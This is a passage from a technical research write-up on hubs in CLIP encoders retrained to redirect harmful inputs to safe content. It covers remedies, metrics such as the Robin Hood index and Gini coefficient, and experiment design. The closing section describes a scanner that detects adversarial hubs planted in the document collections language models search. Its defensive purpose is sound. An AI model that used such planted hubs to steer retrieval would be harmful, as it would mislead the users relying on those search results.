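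The conflict disappears if the gallery contains only safe images, because the correction can then only replace one safe result with another. In a mixed gallery, the operator could penalize every unsafe image at least as much as the most penalized safe image, so that any safe image ranked above an unsafe one would stay above it. Both solutions require the operator to know which images are unsafe, and an operator who knows that may prefer to remove them. The remaining danger comes from unsafe images that a classifier has missed, which are the ones redirection is supposed to keep out of the results.

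No correction of this kind can separate inputs that have exactly the same embedding. If 500 harmful captions share one, a fixed penalty per photograph changes the ranking in the same way for all of them. They may all return a different ten photographs, but that would move the hub without removing it. Local scaling and mutual proximity have the same limit because they too depend only on distances. If the 500 embeddings differ slightly, a correction might spread the results by giving those differences more weight, but it could just as well amplify noise. Unsafe images that share an embedding with a safe photograph likewise receive the same penalty as that photograph and remain tied with it.

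### Choosing targets before training

Another option is to deal with hubs before they form by correcting how SafeR-CLIP chooses targets, since it favours captions that are already hubs. Correcting for hubs at this stage is safer than doing so in search results, because all the candidate targets are supposed to be harmless.

Suppose a caption about a gun on a kitchen table has a similarity of 0.62 to "a person in a room" and 0.60 to "a kid sitting at a table with some food". Harmful captions of all kinds resemble the first, so its r(g) is 0.60, while the second's is 0.45. SafeR-CLIP's rule would select the first. CSLS scores them 0.64 and 0.75, so it would select the second, which is also the more specific match. CSLS requires comparing all harmful captions with all harmless ones once, which SafeR-CLIP already does to find the nearest captions.

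A penalty makes heavy reuse less likely, while a limit rules it out. A limit of eight or ten, about the most that random choices would produce, would leave most choices alone and mainly affect captions that are hubs. How one enforces the limit matters, as an example with a limit of one shows:

| | Similarity to target A | Similarity to target B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful caption 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Harmful caption 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

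Without a limit, both captions are matched to A, and the average similarity is 0.79. With the limit, matching caption 1 first gives it A and leaves caption 2 with B, at a similarity of only 0.50, so the average falls to 0.65. The assignment with the highest total similarity gives B to caption 1 and A to caption 2, for an average of 0.765.

The strictest version assigns every harmful caption a different target. This suits ViSU in one respect, because the data set has as many harmless captions as harmful ones, and one-to-one assignment can worsen results when the numbers differ. Pan and colleagues tried the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one assignment, as a correction for search results. In the video test, with 1,000 captions and 1,000 videos, it raised R@1 from 43.9% to 48.1%. On Flickr30k, which has five captions for every photograph, it lowered R@1 from 58.8% to 16.2%,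 because four out of five captions received no photograph.

Equal numbers do not ensure good matches, however, and poor matches appear to have caused much of Safe-CLIP's lost accuracy. If ViSU had 300 captions about robberies in shops and only 40 harmless captions about shops, a one-to-one rule would match at least 260 of the robbery captions to other subjects, perhaps to snowboarders again. Allowing up to eight matches per harmless caption would leave room for all 300.

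An exact one-to-one assignment would also take a lot of memory and computing time. A table of similarities between 159,000 harmful and 159,000 harmless captions has about 25 billion entries, which take up roughly 100 gigabytes at four bytes each. The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of captions. Keeping only the 50 most similar candidates for each harmful caption reduces the table to about 8 million entries. If all 50 of a caption's candidates reached their limit, the designer could leave that caption out of training or allow an exception.

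### Training against crowding

Even with good targets, training may crowd harmful inputs together, and the contrastive losses in Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP counteract this only within a batch.

Trosten and colleagues offer a more direct approach, although they developed it for classifying images from a few labelled examples. Their method, noHub, computes new embeddings z₁, …, z_n of length 1 that minimise

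α L₁ + (1 − α) L₂,

with

L₁ = −κ Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ (zᵢ · zⱼ) and L₂ = log Σᵢⱼ exp(κ zᵢ · zⱼ).

Here pᵢⱼ is large for pairs that were similar in the original embedding, and κ is a positive constant. L₁ keeps such pairs together. L₂ is smallest when the embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere, an arrangement without hubs. The weight α balances the two terms. When α is 1, nothing prevents crowding, and when α is 0, nothing preserves the original similarities. The method reduced hubness and improved accuracy with a wide range of classifiers.

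A designer could add a term like L₂ to a redirected encoder's training loss, applied only to the harmful inputs. With κ at 5, L₂ is 6.39 for two harmful captions that share an embedding and 5.70 if their embeddings are at right angles, so training would lower L₂ by separating them. The designer would have to keep this term weak compared with the pull towards the targets, because a strong one would spread harmful inputs over the whole sphere, including the regions that redirection is meant to empty. A safer version would penalise two harmful captions only for being closer together than their targets are. Captions with different targets would then have to stay apart, while two captions about the same kind of scene could remain close.

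Spreading the inputs is easier to reconcile with safety during training than during search. Training also pulls every harmful input towards safe targets, and a designer can check whether that pull still outweighs the spreading. A correction applied during search uses no information about safety.

### Correcting class scores

In zero-shot classification, a fixed penalty per item becomes a fixed offset per class. If retraining has shifted the prompts by different amounts in a common direction, subtracting the right offsets would undo most of the effect. The offsets from Sato and colleagues' formula partly undid the effect after linear correction.

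There is no such formula for a redirected encoder, but one could estimate the offsets by running a sample of ordinary, unlabelled images through both the original and new encoders. The offset for a class is the average change in its score. In the earlier example, retraining raised an image's score for "cat" from 0.27 to 0.29 and for "dog" from 0.26 to 0.30. If this image is typical, the offsets are 0.02 and 0.04. Subtracting them restores the old scores, and the prediction changes back to cat.

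The correction is exact only for images whose scores change by the average amount. An image with the same original scores but twice the similarity to the direction of the shift would score 0.31 for cat and 0.34 for dog. Subtracting the offsets would lower these scores to 0.29 and 0.30, so the image would still be classified as a dog. Estimating separate offsets for different kinds of image, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, would reduce these errors but require a larger sample.

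Offsets based on the change in scores between the two encoders do not require the classes to be equally common, as Sinkhorn normalisation does. Pan and colleagues report that Sinkhorn normalisation also improves classification on ImageNet, but ImageNet's test set has equally many pictures of every class. If a user has 90 pictures of dogs and 10 of cats, a method that forces each class to receive 50 predictions must label at least 40 dogs as cats.

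An offset cannot restore a prompt's lost meaning. If the new revolver prompt points mostly towards typical harmless content, raising its score will label more images as revolvers, but many of those images will show other things. A simple alternative is to keep the original text encoder's prompts for ordinary classes and use the new encoder only for images. This works only if the new image embeddings still match the old prompts. Safe-CLIP's preservation losses are designed to preserve this match, and anyone with both encoders could check it with a single test on ImageNet. The operator would also have to decide whether the system should still recognise revolvers, because restoring the old prompts removes part of the redirection for those classes.

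### Which remedy suits which problem

None of the trials described above used an encoder redirected for safety, so every remedy in the table is a proposal for such an encoder. The third column lists the evidence from other settings.

| Problem | Remedy | Evidence from other settings | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs inherited from CLIP, in a gallery of safe images | Inverted softmax or dual-bank Sinkhorn normalisation | Higher R@1 for ordinary CLIP | Lower accuracy if the bank covers the gallery poorly |
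| The same hubs, when typical queries are uncertain | Dynamic inverted softmax | No loss of R@1 with bad banks in video search | Little or no effect |
| Hubs for harmful queries, in a gallery of safe images | The same corrections, with harmful captions in the bank | Calculation only | No help if the queries share an embedding |
| Hubs in a gallery that mixes safe and unsafe images | Removing unsafe images before any correction | Calculation only | Unsafe images that a classifier missed may rise |
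| Many harmful captions with the same target | A hub penalty or a limit when choosing targets | CSLS works in search; the limit is untested | Less similar targets |
| Crowding despite separate targets | A loss that compares harmful inputs with each other | Better few-shot classification with noHub | Weaker redirection |
| Classes that gain predictions through a common shift | Offsets from the change in average scores | Partial recovery after linear correction, using a calculated bias | Errors on untypical images |
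| A class prompt that has lost its meaning | The original prompt, if new image embeddings still match it | Calculation only | Loss of redirection for that class |

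## How to measure hubs in a redirected encoder

No one seems to have published k-occurrences for a safety-redirected encoder, so the question needs a new experiment. The closest figures come from a 2026 study of image generators by Yousaf and colleagues, which compared the neighbours of harmless prompts before and after safety training and measured the distance between every pair of 400 harmless prompts. For DES, the rank correlation between the old and new distances was only 0.34, so their order had changed a great deal. Neither comparison shows whether new hubs formed, but the neighbour lists would be enough to calculate k-occurrences among prompts by counting how often each prompt appears in them.

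### Counting targets before any training

The cheapest check needs only the original CLIP and the ViSU captions. One applies SafeR-CLIP's selection rule, which picks the most similar harmless caption for each harmful one, and counts how often it picks each harmless caption. The effective number of targets summarises the result:

1 / Σⱼ pⱼ²,

where pⱼ is the share of harmful captions that have caption j as their target. If every target is equally popular, this is simply the number of targets. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 harmful captions share one target and the other 600 each have their own. There are 601 targets, but the sum is 0.4² + 600 × 0.001² = 0.1606, so the effective number is only about 6.

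For the 159,000 captions in ViSU's training set, the effective number of targets would be 159,000 if every caption had its own target and about 79,500 if targets were chosen at random. A much lower number would show heavy reuse. But the number can be close to 79,500 even when captions about one kind of harm reuse a target heavily. If 400 of 8,000 captions about theft shared a target and all other captions had their own, the effective number for the whole dataset would be about 79,350, almost the same as for random choices. For the theft captions alone, it would be about 380, compared with about 7,600 for random choices. The effective number should therefore also be computed for each of ViSU's 20 categories.

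Differences in wording can also hide reuse. "A man riding a wave" and "a man surfing on a wave" count as two targets, although their embeddings may be nearly identical. Grouping captions whose similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95 and counting the groups would reveal this reuse.

If targets are reused at close to the chance rate in every category, any new hubs in SafeR-CLIP need another explanation. If reuse is heavy, then before examining the redirected encoder, we can use the most frequently reused targets to predict where hubs should form.

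### What to compare

The main comparison is between the original CLIP, the safe-only control, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP. The last three are trained on ViSU with the same settings. ShieldCLIP is harder to include because its training data is different. Poppi and colleagues trained both Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP on each dataset and tested them with harmful captions from ViSUv2. The table shows how often the top result was harmful.

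| Method | Trained on ViSU | Trained on ViSUv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 62.9% | 34.9% |
| ShieldCLIP | 34.5% | 3.5% |

Changing the data made about as much difference as changing the method. A fair test would therefore use either the ShieldCLIP version trained on ViSU or a second safe-only control trained on ViSUv2.

Each encoder needs four separate counts, with equal numbers of harmless and harmful queries:

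| Queries | Gallery of safe images | Gallery of safe and unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Do ordinary searches return the same photographs more often? | Do redirected images enter ordinary searches? |
| Harmful | Do redirected queries concentrate on a few photographs? | Do they still find unsafe images? |

ViSU's test set has about 5,000 entries, enough for a safe gallery of 5,000 images and a mixed one of 10,000. The counts should also cover searches from images to captions, because SafeR-CLIP's safety results differed widely between the two search directions.

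Safe and unsafe images in the mixed gallery need separate counts. If redirection works perfectly, no query returns an unsafe image, so the unsafe half of the gallery consists of antihubs. A single figure for the whole gallery would make this success look like severe hubness.

For zero-shot classification, one compares the number of predictions for each class with the number of images that belong to it. Sato and colleagues recommend reporting the concentration of predictions alongside accuracy, relative to the unmodified model. For search, they suggest measuring each item's k-occurrence, the number of queries for which it appears in the top k results.

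### Four measures besides skewness

Let nⱼ be the k-occurrence of item j, n̄ the average and m the number of items in the gallery.

The Robin Hood index is the share of places in the result lists that one would have to take from items above the average and give to items below it to make all k-occurrences equal:

Σⱼ |nⱼ − n̄| / (2 Σⱼ nⱼ).

Feldbauer and colleagues include it in their software along with skewness.

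The Gini coefficient, which Sato and colleagues used for class predictions, also works for k-occurrences. With the counts sorted from lowest to highest and r as the position in that order, it is

2 Σᵣ r nᵣ / (m Σᵣ nᵣ) − (m + 1)/m.

The antihub share is the percentage of items that appear in no list. The top-1% share is the percentage of all list places taken by the most frequent 1% of items. It is equivalent to the ratio that Salvy and colleagues reported, because if these items appear 8.8 times as often as the average item, they take 8.8% of the places.

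The first two columns of numbers below are for the earlier five-photograph example, before and after adding three handgun captions to the queries. The last column is for the perfectly even gallery of 10,000 images, after 500 of the 10,000 queries moved to one target.

| Measure | Five photographs, before | Five photographs, after | 10,000 images, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness | 0.77 | 0.57 | 31.6 |
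| Robin Hood index | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Antihub share | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Top-1% share | – | – | 6.0% |

In the small example, skewness fell while the Robin Hood index and the Gini coefficient rose. In the large gallery, ten enormous hubs barely change the latter two measures but strongly affect skewness.

The Robin Hood index also stays the same when appearances shift among items that all remain above the average. If the average is 10, two items with 60 appearances each count the same as one with 100 and one with 20. The Gini coefficient distinguishes these cases. The antihub share does not show which items gained the places that antihubs lost, and the top-1% share is unaffected by shifts among the other 99%.

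None of these measures identifies the hubs, so two encoders can have the same scores but completely different hubs. Measuring hubs therefore also requires comparing each item's k-occurrence in the redirected encoder with its k-occurrence in the safe-only control, and checking whether the items near popular targets gained the most.

### Chance, gallery size and duplicates

Some unevenness arises even if the results for every query are chosen at random. The amount depends on the average k-occurrence, which is k times the number of queries divided by the size of the gallery.

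| Measure | Random results, average of 1 | Random results, average of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Skewness | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Robin Hood index | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Antihub share | 37% | Below 0.01% |
| Top-1% share | 4.4% | 1.9% |

An antihub share of 37% is therefore expected by chance at k = 1 with as many queries as images, but would be extreme at k = 10. In the mixed NSFWCaps gallery, which has 1,000 queries and 2,000 images, random results at k = 1 would leave 61% of the images as antihubs.

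Setting k to 1 and 10 would cover the top result and a typical first page. The experimenter should choose these values before seeing the results, because with enough values, one is likely to show an increase by chance.

Gallery size also matters because very central items are most likely to become hubs in small galleries. One could repeat the count with random galleries of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 images, reducing the number of queries in proportion to gallery size. This keeps the average k-occurrence, and therefore the chance baseline, the same.

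Duplicates can distort the counts in either direction. At k = 1, five copies of a popular photograph may split its appearances among them, which makes the hub look smaller. At k = 10, all five may appear together and push out other results. Researchers should merge duplicates before counting, but only if they were already nearly identical in the original CLIP. Merging items that coincide only in the redirected encoder would remove the crowding that the experiment is meant to detect.

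If redirection gives 300 images the same embedding and the software always lists the one with the lowest file number first, that image will look like a hub. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

One of the two main sources of uncertainty is the choice of queries. A simple check is to split the queries into two halves, identify the hubs with one half and measure their k-occurrences with the other. Items that looked like hubs only by chance will fall back towards the average in the second half. Resampling the queries with replacement, a common way to estimate uncertainty, works less well here because duplicate queries return the same items, which makes the counts more uneven.

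The second source of variation is training. Yousaf and colleagues used a single random seed. Training each method five times, changing only the seed, would show how much hubness varies between runs.

### Varying the number of targets

One could isolate the effect of target reuse by training copies of the same encoder on the same harmful inputs, with 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 shared targets, or with one target per input.

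The table shows the results to expect from searching 5,000 safe photographs with 5,000 harmful test captions at k = 10. It assumes that the encoder maps every caption exactly to its target and that the targets are scattered at random among the photographs.

| Number of targets | Training captions per target | Test captions per target | Expected Robin Hood index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159,000 | 5,000 | Above 0.99 |
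| 10 | 15,900 | 500 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1,590 | 50 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 159 | 5 | 0.31 |
| One per caption | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |

CLIP's existing hubs could hide the difference between the last two rows, but not the effect of having 100 targets or fewer.

SafeR-CLIP's relative loss suits this experiment better than Safe-CLIP's contrastive one. If all 48 entries in a batch have the same target, a contrastive loss has no other targets to compare it with, so it cannot pull the inputs towards that target. SafeR-CLIP's staged training should be switched off, because it introduces pairs in order of similarity and would treat the versions differently.

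It is difficult to vary only the number of targets, because a single target cannot resemble every harmful caption. If the versions with more targets used the closest matches available, they might be more accurate for that reason alone. The experimenter could measure the captions' average similarity to the single target and choose targets with about the same average similarity for the other versions. The targets should also be equally central, because central targets can create hubs even without reuse.

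In the version with one target per caption, many captions may still end up near the average of their targets if the encoder cannot predict which target belongs to which caption. To check this, one can find the nearest harmless caption to each harmful test caption after training and calculate the effective number of these nearest captions. If it is about 20 rather than the intended thousands, the experiment has not tested separate targets.

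An experiment could also vary the strength of redirection. Poppi and colleagues trained five versions of ShieldCLIP with different loss weights. From the version that most favoured preservation to the one that most favoured redirection, the share of harmful top results for captions fell from 18.9% to 1.5%, while the FID of generated pictures worsened from 15.1 to 19.6. Counting k-occurrences in these versions would show whether hubs grow as redirection gets stronger. This evidence would be weaker than the main experiment's because several weights changed at once.

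### Which results would settle the question

The hypothesis combines three claims: redirection creates hubs, target reuse causes them, and they reduce accuracy. The evidence could support one claim without supporting the others.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Hubness is the same as in the safe-only control for all queries and galleries | Redirection does not create hubs |
| Hubness is higher than in the control and rises as the number of targets falls | Target reuse creates hubs |
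| Hubness is higher than in the control but does not depend on the number of targets | Redirection creates hubs in another way, such as a common shift |
| Hubness rises only for harmful queries, and accuracy on harmless tasks stays the same | The hubs are real but do not explain the lost accuracy |
| Hubness rises for harmless queries while their accuracy falls | Hubs may explain part of the loss |
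| Harmful test inputs do not reach their targets | The experiment says nothing about target reuse |

An increase should count only if it is larger than the differences between training runs of the control and appears in most runs of the redirected encoder. To support a finding of no effect, the experimenter should also decide in advance how large an increase would matter, such as two percentage points in the top-1% share. Otherwise, a small experiment could miss a large effect and appear to refute the hypothesis.

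Even if hubness and accuracy change together, something else could be causing both changes. One can test this by applying the same hubness correction to the control and the redirected encoder. If the correction raises R@1 for harmless captions by 3 points in the control and by 8 in the redirected encoder, the extra 5 points suggest that hubs added by redirection were reducing accuracy. Equal gains would suggest that the correction only removed hubs both encoders shared. This test should use a gallery of safe images, because the correction could bring unsafe results back in a mixed gallery.

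### What hub detectors can add

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner, built to catch attacks, that finds hubs in the document collections language models search before answering. It runs many sample queries and scores each item by how often it appears in the results, how high it ranks and how close it is to the queries.

The scanner then measures how far each score lies above the median, relative to the typical distance from the median. Extreme hubs barely affect this typical distance, but they inflate a standard deviation, which would make them look less unusual. The method needs a reasonably large k, because if more than half the items never appear, the median and the typical distance from it are both zero, and the calculation divides by zero.

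In tests with planted hubs, the scanner found 90% of them by flagging 0.2% of the items, and all of them by flagging 0.4%. Separate scans for each topic also found every targeted hub that the general scan had missed. Topic scans are the most useful feature for redirected encoders, whose hubs may appear only in searches about weapons or drugs.

Other features of the scanner suit redirection less well. One detector flags items that appear in searches on many unrelated topics, so it would not flag a hub that appears only for gun captions. By default, the scanner takes its sample queries from the collection, and a gallery of safe images contains nothing that resembles a harmful query.

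The scanner's risk labels cannot show whether redirection has increased hubness either. The scanner labels every item at or above the 99th percentile as high risk, so it flags about 1% of a collection even if there are no unusual hubs. To test a redirected encoder, one would have to use harmful captions as queries, scan each category separately and compare the underlying scores with those from the safe-only control.
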